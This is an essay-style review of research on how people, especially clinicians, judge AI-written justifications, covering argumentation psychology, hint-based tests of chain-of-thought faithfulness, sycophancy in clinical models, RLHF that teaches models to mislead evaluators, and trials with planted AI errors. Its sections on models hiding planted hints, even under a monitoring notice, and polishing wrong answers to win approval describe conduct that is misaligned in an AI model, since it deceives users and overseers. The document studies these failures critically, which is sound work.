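Mercier and Sperber think much of this research studies reasoning in the wrong setting. Many psychologists assume that reasoning exists to improve an individual's own beliefs, and conclude that it works badly. In 2011 Mercier and Sperber set out the argumentative theory, according to which the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people. Speakers look for support for what they already believe, and can settle for a weak argument because listeners will object if it is not good enough. Listeners need to be more careful, because they would be misled if they accepted every argument and would learn nothing from others if they rejected them all.

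Sperber and others use the term epistemic vigilance for the abilities that protect listeners from being misled. Listeners use some of these abilities to judge whether the speaker is competent and honest. They use others to judge the message, by comparing it with what they already know and, if it comes with an argument, by examining the argument.

Group discussions support the theory. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people first think 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, which someone who missed it can confirm as soon as another person points it out. *Replies to Critics* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) reports that in dozens of experiments where groups cooperated on problems with provable answers, a single member with the right answer nearly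 always convinced the rest.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) compared how people treat their own arguments with how they treat other people's. They gave 237 people five logic puzzles and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. The participants then saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside a different answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one puzzle, the researchers swapped the attributions, so that participants saw their own argument presented as someone else's and an answer they had never given presented as their own.

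About half of the participants (47%) did not report noticing the swap. These participants rejected 56% of their own arguments, and did so more often when the argument was for a wrong answer (66%) than for a right one (41%). As a result, the share with the correct answer to that puzzle rose from 41% to 62%.

A second experiment, with 174 people, produced similar rejection rates of 69% and 43%. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and had a chance to change it. They gained little from writing the argument. Only 17% of those whose quick answer was wrong changed it, compared with 13% of those whose answer was right, and the difference was not significant.

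The results exclude participants who said they had noticed the swap, and who tended to be better at the puzzles. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the research, raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention. Inattention might explain why they kept an answer that was never theirs, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Their skill was limited, though, since they still accepted about a third of their own bad arguments and rejected about two fifths of their good ones.

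Mercier and Sperber also expect people to judge an argument fairly whoever makes it. A speaker's status should affect how hard listeners try to follow the argument, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. For example, a competent reader finds a mathematical proof just as convincing if its author is untrustworthy. Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019) tested this in four experiments in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments*. People's confidence in their own answer did not affect how they judged an argument against it. Their trust in the source sometimes did, but response times and performance on later problems suggested that trust did not directly change their evaluation.

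### An adviser that can argue for either answer

This research gives some reason for optimism about machine advisers. If a program proves its answer to a logic puzzle, a user can check the proof without knowing anything about the program, but most professional advice cannot be checked this way.

Listeners have all the information they need in the bat-and-ball problem, but the strength of the argument in the mole case depends on how common asymmetry is among harmless moles, which the justification does not mention. A reader who takes such a premise on trust is partly relying on the machine's word. In *Role of Trust in Argumentation*, Dutilh Novaes questions whether arguments differ so clearly from testimony in how much trust they need. The usual view is that arguments need little, because the listener personally endorses the premises and sees how they support the conclusion. The difference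 will often be less clear when the adviser knows more than the reader.

Another difference is that the software usually does not have to answer objections. Mercier and Sperber discuss a puzzle in which a man buys a horse for, say, $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He has made $20, but some people subtract $10 because he bought the horse back for more than he had sold it for. In an experiment by Macchi and Bagassi, people who had given a wrong answer changed it after seeing the correct solution only if the explanation dealt with the source of their mistake.

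Mercier and Sperber reply that their prediction concerns group discussion, whereas these participants dealt only with an experimenter. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a justification on a screen is more like the experimenter's explanation than a discussion. Even a correct justification may fail to convince a doctor if it does not address what that doctor has misunderstood. A chatbot that can answer follow-up questions is closer to a discussion partner, but it can also keep defending a wrong answer as the user asks more questions.

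Fluent machine writing may also remove some of the signs that listeners use to judge arguments. According to the argumentative theory, people often begin with weak arguments and improve them only when somebody objects, so a careful listener can expect to find flaws. A language model can write a polished argument for either side at the first attempt, as ChatGPT did with the song lyrics. If a system argues equally convincingly for its right and wrong answers, readers can't use how convincing an argument is to judge whether the answer is right. They may still catch plainly illogical arguments, a possibility that Danry and others have tested with AI explanations.

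Being wary of the source may not make up for this. A survey experiment reported in *The Force of the Argument Source* (Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) found that a source's partiality influenced how people evaluated political arguments, but a program has no obvious party or career to make a reader suspicious.

### Finding fallacies and recognising sound arguments

A careful reader also has to recognise when an argument is sound. Kutepova and Al-Khatib (2025), in *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection*, asked 60 students and recent graduates in the Netherlands to judge ten short statements each. Seven contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a personal attack, and three did not. Another 20 people judged the same statements with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which gave hints on request but was instructed not to say whether their answers were right.

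Kutepova and Al-Khatib report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of fallacies that people found with the share of their accusations that were correct. The unaided group scored 0.76 and the aided group 0.90. Their detailed results also show how each group did on the two kinds of statement:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacies correctly identified | 72% | 94% |
| Sound statements wrongly called fallacious | 46% | 37% |

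The unaided participants rejected almost half of the sound statements. Someone who called every statement a fallacy would have had an F1 score of 0.82, higher than the unaided group's, because 70% of the statements were fallacious and F1 does not count correctly identified sound statements. Both groups did worst on the sound statements, and aided participants asked for the most hints on them. Kutepova and Al-Khatib suspect that personal beliefs played a part, since some sound statements concerned controversial subjects such as mandatory vaccination.

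The aided group did better on both kinds of statement, but the hints may not have been the reason. Participants used them in only 22.5% of cases. The researchers also did not assign people to groups at random, and the aided group included only people with a strong record on earlier tasks. The high rate of false accusations among unaided readers does not depend on that comparison. It may partly reflect the task, because people asked to look for fallacies will probably find more than they would in ordinary reading. But instructions to scrutinise a machine's reasons could have the same effect on doctors, who might then reject more good advice.

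### Which errors readers should catch

Belief bias and the argumentative theory lead to the same main prediction, that people will check a machine's reasons most carefully when they disagree with its conclusion. In the earlier example of 100 moles, the software classifies 80 correctly and the doctor, working alone, classifies 70 correctly. They agree about 70 moles, and both are wrong about 10 of those. The doctor is likely to miss these 10 errors even if the software's reasons are poor, because she already agrees with its conclusion.

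They disagree about the other 30, and the software is right about 20 of them. Suppose the doctor judges the software's arguments as well as participants in the first swapping experiment judged their own, accepting 59% of the arguments for right answers and rejecting 66% of the arguments for wrong ones. She would then get about 18 of the 30 right, bringing her total to 78 out of 100. That is better than she would do alone but slightly worse than the 80 she would get by always deferring to the software. If she accepted 80% of the arguments for right answers and rejected 70% of those for wrong ones, her total would be 83. Reading the reasons can therefore give better results than always deferring, but only if the reader judges them fairly well.

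How well users can judge the machine's reasons probably depends on the kind of error. Lay users have a reasonable chance of catching a contradiction, or a faulty step when the argument contains everything needed to check it. They are unlikely to notice that a true statement is only weak evidence, or that the justification leaves out an important fact. A specialist can notice both if she has the relevant knowledge, and irrelevant technical language is less likely to impress her. But she may also start with a firmer opinion about the case, which could make her quicker to accept a bad argument for her own diagnosis and to reject a good argument against it.

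The photocopier study suggests, more tentatively, that the stakes matter too. If so, empty reasons should be most persuasive in routine decisions, where users see little to lose by agreeing.

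## What machine-written justifications are like

Some flaws in machine-written justifications are much easier to spot than others, so it matters which ones they contain. Researchers who studied these texts found some obvious mistakes, but many of the problems give the reader no sign that anything is wrong.

### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation is faithful by introducing a cause for its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They add a hint that points to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, for example that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B, and ask the model to think step by step. If the model would have chosen A without the hint but now chooses B, a faithful explanation would mention the hint rather than rationalise the answer by arguing for B from the subject matter alone.

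In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints suggesting an answer could change which answers language models chose, while the models' explanations did not mention the hints. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, repeated the test on 11 newer models in December 2025, using exam-style questions from many subjects and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows the share of responses that mentioned the hint, first with an instruction to think step by step and then with an added notice that researchers were monitoring the reasoning.

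| Model | Ordinary instruction | With monitoring notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (few trials) | 57.1% | 33.3% |
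| All models | 20.7% | 21.8% |

The percentages cover all responses, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so they do not show that four explanations in five were unfaithful. In one trial, a tag marked a false expansion of "GDP" as the verified answer. The model correctly chose "gross domestic product" and did not mention the tag. Because the tag had not caused the answer, the explanation left out nothing that mattered.

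Mehta's other counts allow a better estimate. Across these two conditions, models chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint in 382 of 3,819 responses, or 10%. Only 811 responses mentioned the hint. Even if all of those also chose the hinted answer, at least 32% of the responses that chose it didn't mention the hint. The estimate is still approximate, because a model might have picked the same wrong option without any hint. Mehta also detected mentions by searching for keywords, including phrases as common as "note that", and nobody checked the results by hand.

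When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, 99.4% of the replies in the ordinary condition were yes. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out, which goes well beyond the evidence. The question was leading, and the models could presumably reread the hint before replying. In a separate experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported finding one 68.2% of the time. The paper's figures also conflict. It lists 317 cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it and then denied noticing it, but its confirmation rates allow for only about 33 denials.

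Ordering models to report hints brought the rate of mentions to 100% in the main experiment. In a follow-up, however, it cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and increased how often models followed wrong hints from 29.5% to 53.2%.

A cleaner test counts only the cases in which the hint appears to have worked. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 freely downloadable models chose the hinted answer over the correct one. These models write a long chain of thought before a shorter visible answer. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A user who read only the answer would have found a mention of the hint in about 33% of cases, and one who also read the chain of thought would have found it in about 88%. Hiding chains of thought, as Lack and colleagues propose,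 would therefore have removed the only mention in more than half of these cases, although a busy user might not have read that far. In earlier tests quoted in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), chains of thought acknowledged the hint less often, only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Hidden influences in medical and other decisions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92%, 86% and 89% correctly. The researchers then added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others.

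It makes some sense for a system built to take instructions to follow such a hint. But a doctor who did not know about the hint usually could not have told from the explanation that the answer came from it.

In practice the hint may come from a doctor who writes "I suspect melanoma, what do you think?" Of the seven kinds of hint that Mehta compared, models most often followed the one about a user's belief (45.5% of the time), and 43.6% of responses mentioned it. They followed an appeal to a textbook nearly as often, but mentioned it in 71.8% of responses. By Goldman's reasoning, software that would have agreed with the doctor whether or not the doctor was right adds little as a second opinion, even if it cites asymmetry and an irregular border.

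Other influences are harder to find because no researcher planted them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that significantly change a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but are missing from most of its explanations. The search found such factors in hiring. A recruiter who read each explanation carefully would be unlikely to find them, because they show up only when someone compares many decisions.

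The models did better on another test. Afolabi and colleagues gave them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then a question with a different correct option. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, whereas earlier research, including work by Turpin and colleagues, had found that the position of an answer could sway models.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret. The models quoted facts from the question to support each step of their reasoning, and the researchers blanked out those facts one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that the answer didn't depend on many of the stated steps. But a well-supported diagnosis should stay the same when a single finding is missing. If a mole is asymmetrical, multicoloured and growing, a doctor should suspect melanoma even without knowing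 that its border is irregular.

### Valid arguments with invented premises

An explanation may contain good reasons even if it conceals what caused the decision. In *The Fallacy of Explainable Generative AI*, Musi and Palmieri (2024) examined the reasons themselves in a small pilot study of GPT-4, which is now an old model. They asked it to choose between two applicants for a data science job and between two applicants for a loan, and to justify each choice in three sentences using an analogy, a cause and its effect, or a counterfactual (a claim about what would have happened otherwise). They repeated each request 30 times and classified the justifications by hand.

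GPT-4 chose the same person every time, but its justifications differed between hiring and lending. In hiring, 87% were causal, such as the claim that experience building conversational agents would make the applicant good at the job. In lending, 87% were analogies, mainly to similar past customers, although the prompt hadn't described any.

Musi and Palmieri judged 6% of the hiring justifications (about two of the 30) and none of the loan justifications fallacious. They found what they called hallucinations more often, in 23% of the hiring justifications and 7% of the loan justifications. These included nonsense, statements that conflicted with the applicants' data, and arguments that were not of the type announced, such as an analogy presented as a cause.

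Even these categories do not cover all the weaknesses. One of GPT-4's justifications counted the chosen applicant's degree in computational social science as a science and technology subject, while another described it as not explicitly one. None mentioned that the rival's degree, in computational biology, was clearly a science and technology subject. A recruiter would have to see both applications to notice the omission.

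An older model, GPT-3.5, made a cruder mistake. It usually recommended the loan applicant with more debt, and its justification sometimes included the false claim that she had the lower outstanding balance. She owed £15,000 on her credit card, while the other applicant owed £4,500. Anyone who compared the two figures could have caught the error.

Musi and Palmieri also gave GPT-4 only the applicants' names. When asked simply to think step by step, it often chose nobody and replied that it had no information (74% of the time in hiring and 43% in lending). A more elaborate prompt required it to write one argument of each type, test each with a critical question, such as whether the two situations it compared were really alike, and keep only those that passed. Musi and Palmieri rated the resulting explanations as the best in the study, more persuasive and less likely to be fallacious. But with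 this prompt, GPT-4 chose somebody every time. It justified one choice with an invented claim that the applicant had successfully led a data science team at a start-up.

The researchers wanted to see how the model would argue without data, so they did not count its invented facts against it, but a user of decision support would have to. The argument about the start-up is reasonable if its premise is true, and checking the logic would not reveal that the premise is false.

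Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in medicine in *Deception in clinical large language models*, an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They distinguish "deception", in which a model's output misrepresents its reasoning or abilities, from hallucination, which they attribute to gaps in knowledge. In one of their examples, a care robot's ChatGPT-based software told users in nursing facilities that it could set medication reminders when it could not. They accept that language models have no human-like intent, so "deception" here describes the effect on the user. They report that nobody has measured how common such behaviour is in health care.

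Their article also covers sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to want. In one test, researchers asked models for a letter persuading patients to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent because of side effects. The request makes no sense, because the two drugs are pharmacologically the same. The models had the information to recognise this, but the leading ones wrote the letter every time. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes the same general failure to challenge illogical medical requests and reports that targeted training made models respond to them more accurately.

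Lay readers may not see much difference between better and worse medical answers. Afolabi and colleagues asked five doctors and ten lay people to rate three models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The doctors rated ChatGPT's replies highest on accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all three models about equally well. Among ChatGPT's replies, those that the doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

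### How training on approval can reward convincing errors

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them, and the developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will approve of. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This procedure does not have to establish whether an answer is true, so it rewards true answers only to the extent that people can recognise them.

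Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, and people approve of a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Training that rewards approval can raise this rate by making more answers right, but also by making the wrong answers more convincing, which increases *w*.

If a model is right half the time, and people approve of 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. If training then makes the wrong answers more polished, so that people approve of 70% of them, the rate rises to 75%. Accuracy alone would have to rise to 87.5% to have the same effect. The polish also weakens the incentive to improve accuracy afterwards, because ten extra points of accuracy would have added four points of approval before but now add only one.

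Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods and no instruction to mislead. In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In a second task, a model wrote short computer programs, and the researchers rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because they had found that people checking code mostly relied on a few such tests.

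They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with bonuses for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
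|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first setting, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Their approval rate rose much less, by only 6 points, so they must also have rejected more right answers than before.

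Wen and colleagues compared the model's arguments before and after training. Training had removed many of the flaws that people are good at spotting. Before it, the model often defended wrong answers badly. It might begin by arguing for A and end by arguing for B, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a reader cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also picked out passages that favoured its answer, kept its argument consistent and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

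The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and these programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than they had for the earlier model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the effect, and that developers can weaken it where they can reliably check answers. The study used small models that are now outdated, and its readers had little time, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. Reddy and colleagues cite a finding that people accepted misleading answers up to 70% of the time, which appears to be the figure in the second row. That finding comes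 from reading-comprehension questions and does not directly measure how doctors respond.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

If training can make wrong answers more convincing, developers need to measure how well justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure of error verifiability that Zhu and colleagues propose is called *v*<sub>bal</sub>, for "balanced verifiability". A reader first judges whether an answer is right without seeing any justification. This baseline judgement can be right or wrong, and so can the answer, which gives four groups of cases. Readers then judge the answers with the justifications in view, and *v*<sub>bal</sub> is the average of their accuracy in the four groups:

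*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + *v*<sub>3</sub> + *v*<sub>4</sub>).

| | Answer | Baseline judgement | What a good justification does | Score if the reader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>1</sub> | Right | Right | Keeps the reader's agreement | 1 |
| *v*<sub>2</sub> | Right | Wrong | Wins the reader over | 1 |
| *v*<sub>3</sub> | Wrong | Right | Leaves the reader unconvinced | 0 |
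| *v*<sub>4</sub> | Wrong | Wrong | Exposes the error | 0 |

A reader who accepts every answer scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, however accurate the model is. A reader who rejects every answer also scores 0.5. To score higher, a reader has to tell some right answers from wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could collect from people, so they mostly used three small commercial language models as readers. The models could reason briefly before giving their baseline judgement but had to answer at once when they saw a justification. The scores therefore measure how accurately the models judged when shown a justification, not simply how much it helped.

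They followed two open models through successive stages of training. In one stage, preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. For the model Tulu 3.1, solving school-level arithmetic problems, the scores before and after this stage were:

| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the raters had accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
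| Right answers they had rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Wrong answers they had caught | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Wrong answers they had missed | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| *v*<sub>bal</sub> | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The largest change was in the last group of wrong answers. Before preference training, the justifications led raters to catch 72% of the errors they had missed at first, compared with 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training removed signs of error by making all the justifications more fluent.

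At this stage, *v*<sub>bal</sub> fell only on arithmetic. On the other three sets of questions, it rose for both models. Across the two models and four sets, 14 of the 16 scores for right answers went up and 14 of the 16 for wrong answers went down. The raters had become more willing to accept answers in general, like the doctors in the invented example who accepted more advice of both kinds once they saw an explanation. Whether *v*<sub>bal</sub> rose or fell depended on whether the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones.

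Fluency may be only part of the explanation. Tulu's accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 66% to 82% at this stage, and the mistakes that remained may have been harder to spot for other reasons. The scores also vary in ways the paper does not explain. For the finished version of Tulu on the same problems, the paper reports a score for missed errors of 0.656 in one place and 0.506 in another. That gap is larger than the fall from 0.717 to 0.602.

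More accurate models often scored worse. On the arithmetic problems, three small models that were right 75% to 88% of the time had *v*<sub>bal</sub> scores between 0.760 and 0.804. Four others, right 93% to 98% of the time, scored between 0.569 and 0.653, and their lower scores came almost entirely from the wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3's justifications, for example, led raters to catch only 7% of the errors they had missed at first. But these scores rest on very few errors, because each test had 200 questions and a model that is right 98% of the time gets only about four of them wrong.

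Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on harder mathematics problems, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest *v*<sub>bal</sub> of all seven models, 0.833. A model can evidently be highly accurate and still write justifications that expose its errors.

### How far the raters resemble people

Zhu and colleagues compared their raters with 19 university students selected with a test of mathematics and English. Each student judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems without justifications and eight others with them. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications (127 of 152 judgements) and 80.9% of the time with them (123 of 152). This difference of four judgements is no evidence that justifications do harm, but there is also no sign that they helped these students, even though the students had only a few minutes for each problem and could not use scratch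 paper.

The raters and the students agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters needed less help when they did more of the work themselves. When they had to judge an answer at once, they were right 55% of the time without a justification and 85% with one. When they could reason about the problem first, they reached 85% without a justification. A justification seems to help most when readers have not worked through the problem themselves, which is also when they are least able to check it.

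Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that weaker and stronger models react differently to the same reasoning. They asked several models to judge factual answers, of which only 23.2% were right, first without and then with the chain of thought behind them. Converted into separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, the results for three of the judges were:

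| Judge | Right answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84%, 96% | 50%, 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91%, 75% | 45%, 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91%, 56% | 29%, 8% |

The reasoning led the weakest of these judges to accept almost every answer. The two stronger judges, Claude and DeepSeek, became more sceptical and made more correct judgements overall. Claude improved because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected more answers, both right and wrong. It did not get better at telling them apart, since the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 62 percentage points to 48. DeepSeek's gap grew slightly, from 46 points to 52.

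Tu and colleagues also tested fluency directly by inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less fluent without making it false. Almost all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. False insertions had a larger effect, so the judges responded to content, but they also marked answers down for clumsy writing. They may be poor stand-ins for human readers on this point, since nobody gave the same altered texts to people.

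Better writing alone did little to improve error verifiability. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language. The results were inconsistent, and all three styles lowered *v*<sub>bal</sub> on the arithmetic problems. Making only the answers the models were least confident in sound more hesitant worked no better than making every answer sound hesitant, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

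The helpful rewrites added information. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by 0.02 to 0.08. Comparing attempts did not work reliably for factual questions, where each claim needs checking separately. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and the rewriting model marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by 0.03 to 0.09.

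## Trials that planted errors in the advice given to clinicians

A highly accurate AI system makes too few mistakes for researchers to study how users respond to them. Researchers who study clinicians therefore often plant errors in the advice. They choose which cases will get wrong advice, then compare clinicians who saw it with clinicians who saw correct advice or none.

The comparison with unaided doctors matters because they often make the same mistakes as the machine. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a simulation in which the AI's errors were its own rather than planted, 56.9% of doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong suggestion when they could see it. But 40.4% matched it when it was hidden, so much of the apparent deference was coincidence.

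If a trial compares clinicians who saw wrong advice with clinicians who saw correct advice, the difference between them combines the harm from the wrong advice with the benefit of the correct advice. To measure the harm alone, the trial needs a group that gets no advice, and to measure the effect of the reasons, it needs a group that sees the wrong advice without them. Most of the trials lack at least one of these groups.

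### How much wrong advice costs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. The radiologists received a suggestion for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system. There was no such system, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

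| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions on the screen made a very large difference to the ratings. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, however, so some of the 60-percentage-point difference among inexperienced readers may reflect help from right suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. If the moderately experienced group would have rated 53% correctly on their own, the right suggestions helped them as much as the wrong ones hurt them, by about 28 points each.

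Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from a language model in a trial that *NEJM AI* published in 2026, after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources.

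For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half saw the recommendations unaltered. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

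The doctors had to list three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025). Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the results. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The preprint also reports scores for the final diagnosis alone of 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

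The averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the cases were equally hard and the errors did not affect performance on the other three, the doctors must have averaged about 62% where the advice was wrong, about 23 points below the comparison group. The loss was probably larger among those who read the advice, since some participants never consulted it.

But this trial also had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether the planted errors made the doctors do worse than they would have by themselves or only deprived them of help that the other group received. The errors did harm if the doctors would have scored 80% on those three cases unaided, but not if they would have scored 62%. The difference is important to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system.

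### Whether the reasons add to the harm

Neither trial isolates the effect of a justification. Qazi and colleagues had no group that saw the wrong diagnosis without ChatGPT's accompanying text. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the mammography software could display a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking areas of the image, but Dratsch and colleagues did not compare readers with and without it.

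Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, accompanied by no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main hospital placements, according to Solan (2026) in *Study*, a news article about the trial. The explanations were similar in length and format. The misleading ones often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion, so checking the stated facts would not have been enough to expose them.

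| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence, on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The promoted wrong option received about 20% of all answers without an explanation and 64% with a misleading one (the first two rows combined). Explanations also made students more confident, whether or not they were correct. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could not have used their own doubts to decide which answers to check.

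The correct explanations, by contrast, produced no significant improvement. Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than true ones do good, at least for these students and this task. This result is puzzling, because students who were willing to follow an explanation to the wrong option should have been just as willing to follow one to the right option, which would have raised their scores far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations described the medicine without pointing as plainly to an answer. If so, the true and false explanations also differed in how directly they recommended an option, and the trial does not fairly compare harm with benefit.

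The students also scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and people with so little relevant knowledge can hardly test an argument. No group saw the wrong answer without an argument, so we can't tell how many students the argument persuaded and how many would have followed the recommendation alone.

An earlier trial did include that comparison. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be responsible. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other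 three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such bias, in which the model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The model's heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, rather than the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. Jabbour told the magazine The Hospitalist that the team had meant these faults to be obvious and expected participants to notice them.

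Without AI, participants made the right judgement 73% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the clinicians made roughly one extra mistake in every nine judgements. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may not have helped, or may have restored more than half of the lost accuracy.

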